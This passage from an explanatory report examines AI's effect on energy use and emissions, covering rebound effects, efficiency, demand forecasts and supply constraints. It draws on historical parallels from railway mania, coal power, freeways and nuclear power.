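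In Chile, a forecasting model up to 15% more accurate than earlier industry standards has helped grid operators waste less wind power. Stern and colleagues mention a Google DeepMind system that raised the economic value of wind energy by 20%, a gain measured in money rather than tonnes of emissions. They also report that Amazon has avoided more than 3 million tonnes of packaging since 2015, though AI was only one of several changes the company made.

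These systems have little in common with the chatbots and coding agents that drive the growth of data centres. Many commercial energy tools use older forms of machine learning, and specialised models usually need many orders of magnitude less energy than the leading general-purpose ones. So most of the savings could probably happen without most of the data centres. The two overlap somewhat, because methods invented for chatbots have improved models that predict the properties of new materials, and researchers increasingly use chatbots too.

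Campaign groups including Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) argue that companies blur this distinction by using the word "AI" for both kinds. The groups reviewed 154 claims that AI benefits the climate, made by companies such as Google and Microsoft and institutions including the IEA. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence, according to *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate did not cite any*, a summary by Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), another of the groups. A claim can be true without citing a paper, so the review doesn't show that the savings are imaginary. More tellingly, the groups found no case in which a consumer chatbot had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

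### The emissions of a larger economy

MIT professor John Sterman explains indirect rebound with electric cars, which can save their owners several thousand dollars a year. Walsh reports that when Sterman asks executives what they would do with the money, they often say they would buy more things or take the family to Disney World, and that trip can cause more emissions than the car avoids. AI could have the same effect on a far larger scale. A firm that produces more with the same staff will pay higher wages, charge lower prices or make larger profits, and whoever receives the money will spend some of it on things that take energy to make.

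Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that without new climate policy, rebound effects are likely to erode or reverse the savings from AI. Their framework is now part of En-ROADS, a climate simulator developed by MIT and Climate Interactive. To project data centres' emissions, En-ROADS multiplies population, output per person, computing per dollar of output, energy per unit of computing and carbon per unit of electricity. A separate setting raises productivity across the economy. It starts at zero because economists disagree widely about the size of the boost, according to Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs*.

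MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) estimates that if AI does not make the world economy larger, AI and data centres directly add about 0.1 °C of warming by 2100. Even a fourfold improvement in AI's energy efficiency barely changes this result, partly because cheaper AI attracts more use. If AI makes the world economy 25% larger and governments adopt no new climate policies, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 °C to 3.6 °C.

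The direct effect may be even smaller than 0.1 °C. In Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS*, data centres' emissions rise from about 0.4 billion tonnes in 2026 to just over 1.25 billion in 2100. If they rose steadily, they would total roughly 60 billion tonnes over that period. As a rule of thumb, a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so 60 billion tonnes would cause about 0.03 °C of warming.

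By the same rule, an extra 0.3 °C corresponds to about 670 billion tonnes, or 9 billion a year for the rest of the century. If the cuts that Stern and colleagues describe arrived in full in 2035 and continued every year until 2100, they would total 210 to 350 billion tonnes, a third to a half of what the larger economy adds. This comparison is rough because the larger economy also emits other gases, and the cuts include them.

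AI could make clean energy cheaper, but that may not be enough to prevent most of the harm from growth. When Sterman simulated halving the cost of new nuclear plants, nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants. But it also replaced wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built, so the benefit to the climate was negligible.

That test covers only one technology, but AI might improve many at once. Users of En-ROADS can combine cheaper renewables, better batteries, more efficient buildings and less deforestation. Climate Interactive finds that these changes together could cut emissions significantly, but that extra growth from AI would offset some of the reduction. The simulator can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to deliver any of these improvements, because the user chooses them.

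### Ten years or seventy-five

The IEA's figures look much milder. Its analysts used economic modelling by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which AI makes the world economy 1.3% to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. They estimate that this would raise world energy demand by 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 EJ. The lower figure is about what the United Kingdom uses now, and the higher one is about what Japan uses. (The IEA gives a looser range of 1% to 4% in its summary.)

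The OECD's forecast and Sterman's scenario appear to disagree mostly because they cover different periods. The OECD's range implies that AI adds about 0.13 to 0.37 percentage points a year to growth. In Sterman's scenario, AI makes the economy 25% larger by 2100, which would take 0.3 points every year until then. The two forecasts are therefore compatible, and the important question is whether AI's boost to growth fades after ten years or lasts for seventy-five.

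Nobody knows whether AI will cut or add emissions in the rest of the economy, and the outcome could fall well outside both forecasts. The IEA cites a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human work, makes the economy grow by 18% a year. At that rate, output would double about every four years, and past links between income and energy use would be a poor guide to future energy use.

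The link between economic growth and energy use also varies by country. The IEA estimates that each extra 1% of output raises energy demand by about 0.7%, because AI helps knowledge-based services most and many of those are in rich countries. Energy use per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while output per person has risen by a quarter. People in poorer countries still spend much of their extra income on things that need a lot of energy, such as vehicles and air conditioning. Over a century, more of the growth could take place there.

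Finally, the result depends on how clean the energy is. In the En-ROADS baseline, data centres use nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100, and the implied emissions from electricity are still about 190 grams of CO2 per kWh, more than half of today's US average. With cleaner electricity, the same growth would cause less warming. The IEA finds that energy policies and technologies affect energy demand far more than AI-driven growth does. Sterman says that with strong policies across the economy, the world could still stay below 2 °C while using AI.

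It is tempting to add up the IEA's figures for 2035 to see whether AI raises or lowers energy use overall.

| Effect in 2035 | Size | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres | 2.5 to 6 EJ | Equipment shipments and tracking of projects |
| Savings from known AI uses | Up to 13.5 EJ less | Case studies, scaled up to whole sectors |
| Extra economic growth from AI | 6 to 19 EJ more | OECD growth model combined with IEA energy models |

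Added together, the three estimates range from 5 EJ less energy use to 25 EJ more, so it is unclear whether AI would raise or lower the total. The IEA advises against adding them because they differ so much in scope and certainty, and it includes only the data centre figure in its main scenarios. The estimates also seem to measure energy at different stages of supply. The growth percentages imply a world total of about 700 EJ, which would include energy lost in power plants and refineries, while the savings refer to the roughly 450 EJ that reaches users.

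### Carbon debt

AI emits now, while most of the savings would come later. Sterman and Turliuk call the emissions that build up in the meantime a carbon debt. Suppose AI adds 100 million tonnes a year for ten years and then saves 100 million tonnes a year for the next ten. After twenty years net emissions are zero, but the atmosphere has held extra carbon dioxide throughout, with a peak of a billion tonnes. The extra warming melts ice, burns forests and ruins harvests, and the later savings don't undo this. Sterman told Walsh, for example, that sea levels "won't fall back".

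The delay could be long. Even if AI helps scientists invent a better way to make cement this year, a company still has to build a pilot plant, raise money, get local support and set up supply chains before the invention has much effect on emissions. Sterman and Turliuk also point out that people use very little of today's AI to work on the climate.

*Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget*, which describes a separate study, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. It rejects the idea that AI is simply good or bad for the climate and argues for building clean power fast enough to keep up with AI. According to Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026), the study estimates that AI could add almost 3 billion tonnes of CO2 before its savings begin to outweigh its footprint.

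Three billion tonnes of carbon dioxide is about a month of the world's energy emissions and would warm the planet by a little over a thousandth of a degree. At the EPA's $190 a tonne, it would do about $570 billion of damage if it were never offset. That is a serious cost, but not a climate disaster by itself. The debt from a larger economy could be far bigger, since the 25% scenario adds more than 200 times as much by 2100. The carbon-debt argument is therefore strongest if AI speeds up growth.

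Many useful investments begin with a carbon debt. Making a wind turbine emits carbon dioxide, which the turbine later offsets by replacing coal and gas. Engineers can predict fairly well how much power a turbine will generate, but the savings from AI depend on inventions that may never arrive. Climate Interactive expects the benefits of AI-assisted climate solutions to outweigh the carbon debt in the long term. However, savings that will probably come at some unknown date are a weaker defence of today's emissions than savings with a predictable date.

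### Do these emissions belong to AI?

If an assessment of whether AI leaves the world better off counts economic growth, it should also count the emissions from that growth. Muller's comparison included the extra income but not the emissions from spending it. The IMF team included both, and in their figures the damage at $190 a tonne is 6% to 8% of the gain.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Each year the world emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy and produces roughly $115 trillion of goods and services, so an average dollar of output comes with a third of a kilogram of carbon dioxide. That does about 6 cents of damage at $190 a tonne and about 40 cents at Bilal and Känzig's $1,200. By this measure growth is still worth having, but at the higher damage estimate it is worth much less than the comparison with data centres alone suggests, especially to people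 who suffer the damage and get none of the income.

Whether AI is responsible for the emissions that come from higher incomes is a separate question. A hospital that cures more patients lets them work longer, earn more and drive more, but nobody holds the hospital responsible for the emissions from their driving. If emissions from higher incomes were a good reason to hold back AI, they would also be a good reason to hold back better schools, faster trains and almost anything else that makes people richer, including in countries where people badly need the money.

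It would still be inconsistent for a company to take credit for the emissions its customers save but ignore those it helps other customers cause. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) describes a deal in which Microsoft supplied AI to help Exxon Mobil produce 50,000 more barrels of oil a day in Texas and New Mexico. Burning that oil would emit about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly 5% of current emissions from all the world's data centres. The net effect would be smaller if other producers pumped less as a result. Microsoft left these emissions out of its carbon accounts. The cuts estimated by Stern and colleagues and the En-ROADS results also leave out this use of AI, so both may be too favourable to AI.

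The answer affects how much cleaner data centres can help. Running them on wind and nuclear power would remove most of the harm if AI is responsible only for the electricity it uses. But if AI is also responsible for the growth it causes, most of the harm would remain, because the extra emissions come from cars, homes and factories.

Charging those emissions to AI would also penalize the most useful tools most. A chatbot that writes birthday poems adds almost nothing to economic output, so it would be charged for little more than the emissions from its electricity, while a tool that halved the cost of building a house would also be charged for the emissions from the cement in every extra house. A carbon price avoids this problem because it applies to the cement and fuel themselves, regardless of what made people rich enough to buy them.

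## How fast will demand grow, and can efficiency contain its energy use?

However much of the wider economy's emissions belongs to AI, the electricity its data centres use certainly does. Three numbers determine how much AI needs:

Energy use = number of tasks × tokens per task × energy per token

Total energy use can rise even when engineers quickly cut the energy used per token. Suppose a service answers 100 million chat requests a day, each using 500 tokens, at 0.0005 watt-hours per token. That comes to 25 MWh a day. A year later, better chips and software have cut the energy per token tenfold, but the number of requests has tripled, and one in a hundred now goes to an agent that processes 500,000 tokens. Ordinary chats now use about 7 MWh a day and agents use 75, so total use has more than tripled, and agents account for about 90% of it.

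Real agents can use much more energy than this. Hausfather's coding sessions averaged about 2.8 million tokens per prompt. Most of these were cache reads, which take little compute, but each prompt used about 600 times as much energy as a typical chat request.

### How fast the three numbers are changing

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in the history of energy. Google reported an even faster fall for its median prompt, 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025. That prompt used 0.24 Wh at the end of the period, which implies about 8 Wh at the start. Part of the fall could come from Google moving ordinary requests to smaller models rather than doing identical work more efficiently.

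Figures in the IEA's full report give some idea of where such savings come from. The best AI chips do 30% to 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Multiplied together, these gains come to a little under fourfold. The rest of a tenfold gain has to come from how companies run the models, for example by processing many requests at once, reusing earlier results or sending easy requests to small specialised models. A company can make some of these changes only once. Better cooling could save at most a sixth of the electricity at the best sites, which use only 10% to 20% more than their computers need.

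Meanwhile, each task is taking more tokens. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average request grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average reply from 150 to 400. Programming rose from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year, and programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 tokens. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so the general public's use has probably changed less.

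The IEA also compares different uses of one open model. A short text reply uses about 0.05 Wh, while an agent task with long reasoning and four to six calls uses about 50 Wh. If a user switched from the first to the second, offsetting the thousandfold increase would take three years even if efficiency improved tenfold every year.

Nobody counts how many tasks AI performs worldwide. But the major providers' active users tripled in about a year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. If energy per unit of work fell tenfold over the same period, those data centres did about 15 times as much work, or five times as much per user. This estimate is rough because the data centres also train models, and the tenfold efficiency gain may not apply to all their work.

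The number of users can't keep tripling for long, because providers will run out of new people. The amount of AI work done per user could grow for much longer. A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day, but the IEA points out that agents can run continuously with nobody waiting for a response. How much people use agents will still depend on the price, because somebody has to find the results worth paying for.

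### Cheaper AI and the Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power attracted new uses. Economists use the term "direct rebound" for the extra use of a service that efficiency has made cheaper. When this extra use outweighs the energy saved, they call it the Jevons paradox.

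*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for direct rebound in computing: efficiency must improve, and demand must be elastic, meaning it responds to price. AI clearly meets the first. Electricity is a small part of AI's cost, so a chip that saved only power would barely lower the price. But most of the gains described above also shorten the time a task occupies an expensive chip, so they can lower the price by about as much as they lower energy use.

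The price elasticity of demand measures the response. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1%. If prices fall exactly in line with energy per task, then:

New energy use = old energy use × (efficiency gain)^(elasticity − 1)

The table applies this formula to a tenfold efficiency gain.

| Elasticity | Use after the gain | Energy use after the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10% of the old level |
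| 0.78 | 6 times as high | 60% |
| 1 | 10 times as high | 100% |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as high | 126% |

The available estimates of price elasticity fall on both sides of 1. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found short-run elasticities just above 1 in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, which they take to mean that the scope for a Jevons paradox is limited. Lisk (2026) estimates an average elasticity of 0.78 for products on OpenRouter. *State of AI* also finds that use responds only weakly to price overall, with some signs of the Jevons paradox among cheap models. This evidence is more mixed than *Expert Assessment* (2025) suggests when it describes rebound as one of the best-supported ways in which AI harms the environment.

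These estimates could overstate or understate how much demand for AI responds to price. When one model gets cheaper, some of its new customers come from rival models, so demand for AI as a whole probably responds less than demand for a single product. Lisk finds that this switching is about 15 times as strong within the open-source and proprietary groups as between them. But short-run estimates leave out products that companies build only after prices fall, which can take years to appear.

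Small differences in elasticity have large effects when prices fall this far. In a later journal article, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. If efficiency rose by as much, then by the formula above, energy use would double at an elasticity of 1.1 and fall by nearly four-fifths at 0.78.

An elasticity near 1 also can't explain how fast the industry has grown. At exactly 1, lower prices increase use just enough to leave total spending unchanged, yet the major providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year. Either the long-run response to price is much stronger than the short-run one, or most of the growth had other causes.

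Demand may also be growing because models are getting better. According to a journal article quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms have used falling prices to move up to more capable models. The median ability score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. When a programmer starts using agents because they have become good enough, not because they have become cheaper, the added use isn't rebound. If most new use is of this kind, efficiency is saving a lot of electricity compared with what AI would otherwise have used, even while the total rises.

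### Why efficiency was enough in the 2010s

Data centres once grew rapidly while using hardly any extra electricity. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that computing in the world's data centres rose about sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Each year, computing grew by roughly a quarter and the energy used per unit of computing fell by about a fifth, which nearly offset the growth.

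Servers became more efficient, and operators learned to run many programs on one machine instead of leaving several machines half idle. Companies also closed small server rooms and moved their work to large cloud data centres, which waste much less power on cooling.

Efficiency gains then began to fall behind demand. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centres' workload grew by 340% from 2015 to 2022, while their electricity use grew by 20% to 70%. That implies energy per unit of work fell by 13% to 17% a year. In the United States, data centres' electricity use rose from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*.

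*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* attributes the change to diminishing returns, since hardware and buildings are approaching their physical limits. This is part of the explanation, because a company can move its servers to the cloud only once, and the best data centres have almost no cooling energy left to save. But AI's efficiency is now improving much faster than data centres' efficiency did in the 2010s. The larger change is in demand. When computing grew by a quarter a year, an annual efficiency gain of a fifth was enough to keep energy use flat. Even a tenfold gain won't do that if the work grows fifteenfold.

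### Chips, turbines and money

In the next few years, equipment shortages will probably limit AI's electricity use more than environmental concern will. Local opposition has some effect. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites a count of at least 75 US projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. But a project that wins approval still needs chips, a power supply and money.

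AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. A new factory takes about two years to start production, so the memory shortage could last until at least late 2027. The war in the Middle East has also cut supplies of helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before the war.

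Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. If those servers ran at the 55% load that Muller assumed for American data centres, each year's new servers would add up to about 120 TWh to annual electricity use, before counting cooling or the retirement of old machines.

Power equipment is also scarce. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. On-site gas plants avoid the wait for a connection, but they need the same turbines.

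Finance may be the most fragile of these limits. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers, so a 100 MW site costs $4 billion to $5 billion. The largest cloud companies and the newer firms that rent out AI chips plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. For comparison, the entire US energy sector invested a little under $600 billion in 2024. According to the IEA, this spending will absorb almost all the cash the large cloud companies generate from their operations, so they are borrowing more.

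Investors have become more nervous about spending on data centres. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the market value of the largest cloud companies and chip designers stopped growing, and firms that rent out AI chips lost almost all the value they had gained since March 2025. The IEA attributes much of the change to concern that this spending is growing so fast while AI's future earnings are uncertain. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money for new data centres, especially for companies that depend on outside investors, but they don't stop projects already under construction.

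While chips are scarce, efficiency gains may not cut electricity use. Companies have a strong reason to keep all their AI chips busy, and a busy chip draws about the same power however many useful tokens it produces. Software that is twice as efficient would therefore double the chips' output and leave their electricity use roughly unchanged. Efficiency would reduce total electricity use only if it led companies to buy fewer chips than they otherwise would, and there is little sign of that in their spending plans.

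### Forecasts to 2030 and 2035

The IEA bases its forecasts on chips for much the same reason. It estimates how much electricity servers will use from the industry's projections of server shipments. In its central forecast, the Base Case, yearly shipments of AI chips are 2.2 times as high in 2030 as in 2025, and data centres' electricity use doubles to about 950 TWh. Khattak's *AI's Energy Hunger Redraws Map of Global Power Demand* puts the same case at up to 1,200 TWh in 2035. The table compares the IEA's four cases.

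| IEA case | What it assumes | Electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, disappointing returns and delays in building | About 700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI as in the Base Case, with smaller and more efficient models | Between Headwinds and Base |
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply shortages | About 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption, and shortages that ease over time | About 1,700 TWh |

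In the highest case, demand would be about 4.4% of the world's electricity, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. The High Efficiency Case holds demand fixed while efficiency improves, so it leaves out direct rebound. If cheaper AI attracts more use, the real saving would be smaller.

The IEA projects 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035. If that figure is for the Base Case, it implies about 290 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, using 700 to 1,700 TWh, the range across the cases, would emit about 200 to 500 million tonnes a year. At the EPA's $190 a tonne, the damage would be about $39 billion to $94 billion a year.

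Other forecasts for the United States allow for faster growth than the IEA's. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects US data centres to use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, depending mainly on how many AI servers companies install and how they run and cool them. EPRI's range for 2030 is 9% to 17% of US electricity, or very roughly 450 to 850 TWh. The United States has about half of the world's data centre capacity, and half of the IEA's 950 TWh is 475 TWh, near the bottom of EPRI's range.

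Requests for grid connections are a much worse guide to future demand. In Texas, large customers, mostly data centres, had requested about 63 GW by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Some requests are speculative and many of the projects will never go ahead, so a forecast that added them all up would be far too high.

Data centres also account for only a small part of the growth in world electricity use. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world demand will rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. That two-year increase is more than four times the five-year increase for data centres in the Base Case. The IEA also expects the world's power-sector emissions to rise by about 1% in 2026 and level off in 2027, because renewable and nuclear generation are growing too.

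### How reliable these forecasts are

Forecasts of computing's electricity use have a poor record, and the most famous failures were far too high. In 1999 some analysts wrongly predicted that the internet would soon use a huge share of American electricity. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, Andrae and Edler (2015) projected that data centres would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, three times the IEA's current projection, and even their best case was above 1,100 TWh. Such forecasts usually went wrong because they projected rapid growth in data traffic but underestimated how much more efficient the equipment would become.

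Forecasters who learned that lesson could make the opposite mistake. A forecast that extended the flat trend of the 2010s would have missed the growth in American data centres' energy use after 2018, much of which came from AI servers.

The IEA's method avoids the worst of both errors in the short run, because it counts the machines that use the electricity. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projections, and its estimate for 2030 rose only from 945 to 950 TWh between its 2025 and 2026 reports. But one accurate year is weak evidence about the next ten, and the industry's shipment projections reach only about five years ahead. The IEA thinks electricity use after 2030 could exceed its present cases, as factories catch up with orders and AI agents spread. It also warns that the pace of growth will depend on market sentiment, including the returns investors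 expect from data centres.

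## What happened when earlier infrastructure was built at speed?

Nervous investors, bad forecasts and angry residents have all interrupted construction booms before. This section covers six cases, from British railways to cryptocurrency mining, and the evidence on them is uneven. In one case, American coal power, economists have measured the benefit and the harm in the same places, which nobody has yet done for AI.

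### Railways that ruined their investors

At the peak of Britain's railway mania in the 1840s, Parliament passed about 272 Acts authorising 9,500 miles of proposed railway, according to The Property Chronicle. Railway investment reached £44 million in 1847, very roughly 7% of national income. By comparison, the $715 billion that cloud and chip-rental companies plan to invest in 2026 equals about 2.4% of the US economy, and some of it will be spent abroad.

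People bought railway shares with a small deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company called for it. Many bought more than they could afford, hoping to sell at a profit before the calls came. Credit tightened in 1847 while the calls kept coming, so shareholders had to sell and prices collapsed. Companies left about a third of the authorised lines unbuilt.

Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors could have known better, because trustworthy figures available at the time showed that there would not be enough traffic to pay for all the new railway lines. Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters were among those who still bought shares. The mania was a disaster for investors, but Odlyzko also notes that it gave the country a very useful nationwide network. Shareholders paid for much of this network, which benefited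 passengers and freight customers.

Booms of this kind can be profitable for investors. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier British railway mania, in the 1830s, that was just as speculative but made money. As a share of the economy, it was comparable to about $2 trillion in the United States in 2010.

Nobody measured the environmental harm of the railways. The objectors were mostly landowners, whom Parliament let the companies force to sell, and people who wanted to keep the countryside as it was. In 1844 the poet William Wordsworth campaigned against a line into the Lake District, which opened three years later but stopped short of Lake Windermere. Objections like these changed routes and raised the price of land, but a credit crisis ended the boom.

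### Coal power, which saved infants and then killed them

US electricity production rose sevenfold between 1938 and 1962, mostly because utilities built coal plants. The plants had almost no pollution controls. Demand was certain, since a quarter of American households still had no electricity in 1940.

*Canary in a Coal Mine* (Clay, Lewis and Severnini, 2016, revised 2022) examines how this expansion of coal power affected infant mortality. It focuses on infants because they respond quickly to the air around them and haven't lived anywhere else. The data cover 270 coal plants that opened in those years and more than 1,000 new generating units at existing sites.

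Most of the pollution came down within 30 miles of a plant, so the economists compared infant mortality in counties within 30 miles of a new plant with that in counties 30 to 90 miles away, before and after it opened. Infant mortality had moved in parallel in the two groups until construction began, so the plant probably caused the later gap. On average, a plant raised infant mortality in the nearby counties by 2.1%, or 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births, which means three more deaths a year in a county with 5,000 annual births.

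The average combines two different results. A new plant raised infant mortality significantly where electricity was already widespread, but had no significant effect where it was scarce, because the benefits of electricity there roughly offset the harm from smoke. Electric stoves replaced coal stoves that filled kitchens with smoke, and electric pumps gave homes running water. Farm families without electricity had spent more than ten hours a week fetching water.

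Additional coal capacity reduced infant deaths before 1950 and increased them afterwards. Clay and colleagues found the same reversal within individual places. On balance, capacity added in the first ten years after a plant arrived saved lives, and later additions increased deaths. Each extra megawatt did about as much harm as the last, but it did less good once most homes had power, as 94% of American homes did by 1950.

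House prices followed the same pattern. In the 2016 version of the paper, Clay and colleagues split counties into two groups by the share of homes with electric lighting in 1940, which averaged 55% in the lower group and 96% in the higher one. A large increase in the coal burned nearby (one standard deviation) raised house values by 4.8% in the less electrified counties and lowered them by 10.4% in the more electrified ones. They also estimated that by 1962 the growth in coal power since 1938 was causing about 3,500 infant deaths a year.

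The study may understate the benefit of new plants because their electricity reached homes well beyond 30 miles, so the comparison counties gained too. It also leaves out adults, who probably suffered most of the deaths from pollution, and does not count effects on the climate.

Fabric filters, already in use by mid-century, would have cost about $170,000 for each infant life saved, at a time when Americans valued a life at about $1 million (both in 1990 dollars). By 1912, 23 of the 28 largest American cities were trying to control smoke, but most of their laws did little. People could see soot, but researchers did not publish evidence on the daily effects of moderate pollution until the 1970s. Congress passed the first Clean Air Act in 1963, and utilities began experimenting with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide, only in the late 1960s. Until then, utilities reduced exposure mainly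 by building larger plants farther from cities.

American coal power is the clearest historical example of the difference between the total test and the marginal test. As a whole it may well have been worth having, but a plant that opened in 1960 in a fully electrified county killed more infants than it saved.

### Freeways and the people beside them

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 gave American states money to build 41,000 miles of interstate highway in 13 years. Drivers wanted the roads, and by 1990 Americans were driving more than three times as many miles a year as in 1956. At first, highway engineers could put the routes almost wherever they liked, but protests then spread to at least 50 cities, mainly among residents of central neighbourhoods. The best-known opponent was the writer Jane Jacobs, who fought a planned expressway across Lower Manhattan.

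*Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) tested whether the protesters' objections were justified. A freeway makes other places quicker to reach, but it also brings noise, dirty air and a barrier across local streets. Residents near the centre of a city already live close to jobs, so they gain little from faster journeys, and they get most of the nuisance. People in the suburbs gain much more. If this is right, neighbourhoods beside freeways should have lost residents in city centres but not in the suburbs.

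In 64 metropolitan areas between 1950 and 2010, the populations of neighbourhoods within 2.5 miles of the centre grew 27% more a mile from a freeway than right beside one. More than five miles out, the difference disappeared or reversed. Planners may have sent freeways through areas that were already declining, so the economists also estimated the effect using only the part of each freeway's location that they could predict from a 1947 national plan, old railway lines and explorers' routes, none of which had much to do with a neighbourhood's prospects in the 1950s. This gave a larger but much less precise estimate of the harm.

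Brinkman and Lin estimated the value of the harm with a model of where people live and work in the Chicago area. In the model, a freeway makes the neighbourhoods next to it about 18% less pleasant, an effect that nearly disappears after 2.4 miles. Removing the nuisance while keeping the faster journeys would be worth about 5% of residents' income, or between 2% and 10% depending on the assumptions. About half of this comes from the freeway acting as a barrier, which slows short local trips or stops people making them.

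Despite that large loss, the authors think freeways probably brought net benefits to the country. They argue that planners could have had most of the gain with much less harm by keeping freeways away from downtowns or burying them. Burying existing freeways is expensive. Boston spent about $15 billion on its "Big Dig".

The protests changed what the states built. Brinkman and Lin compared finished freeways with a 1955 government plan by correlating each neighbourhood's distance to the nearest planned route with its distance to the nearest finished one. A correlation of 1 would mean the states built exactly what was planned. Within 10 miles of city centres, the correlation fell from 0.85 for freeways opened in 1955–57 to 0.68 by 1993. By then, Congress had required public hearings and environmental reviews, and some cities had stopped projects altogether.

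But many routes were moved rather than cancelled. Later freeways increasingly ran along rivers and railway lines, and through neighbourhoods that were less dense, more Black and less educated. Residents there may have been less able to use the new hearings. With the reforms, some of the harm shifted from people who could organise to people who couldn't.

### What stopped nuclear power?

American utilities cancelled more than half the reactors they ordered, including every one ordered after 1973. They placed their last order in 1978. The next year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and many writers blame the industry's decline on the accident and the public fear that followed.

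In *Three Mile Island* (2013), the energy researchers Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey disagree, pointing out that about 40% of the cancellations came before the accident. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, lists other causes that he and Hultman think mattered more. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the oil shock of 1973, but by the late 1970s it was growing by about 3%. A utility that started a ten-year project expecting demand to double would have seen it rise by about a third. By 1975 the industry had 35% more capacity than it needed at peak times, about twice its usual target, and the margin stayed above 30% until at least 1984. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980. Companies had also begun building reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished.

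This argument counts strongly against the accident as the main cause, but less strongly against opposition, which began much earlier. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, which argues for nuclear power, reports that opponents challenged 73% of the licence applications filed between 1970 and 1972. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the Seabrook site in New Hampshire. Opponents could therefore have contributed to some of the cancellations before 1979.

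The dispute is also about costs. Reactors under construction in 1979 took about 13 to 17 years to finish and cost up to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Pielke mainly blames safety rules that regulators changed during construction, which forced builders to redo finished parts. French costs rose much less. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. New rules would raise those expenses, but so would poor management and unfinished designs, so the figure fits both explanations.

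Cost and opposition are also hard to separate because each made the other worse. If a utility had borrowed $1 billion at 10% and a lawsuit or a new rule delayed the plant by five years, the debt would have grown to $1.6 billion before the plant sold any power. The same delay would have added much less debt at 3%. Protesters also responded to the companies' decisions. Between 1960 and 1995, protest against nuclear power increased after a company cancelled a reactor and faded after a company decided to finish one.

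Weak demand probably explains most of the missing orders, because a utility with far too many power plants has no reason to order another. Opposition and the rules that followed the accident matter more for the reactors already under construction, which became slower and more expensive to build.

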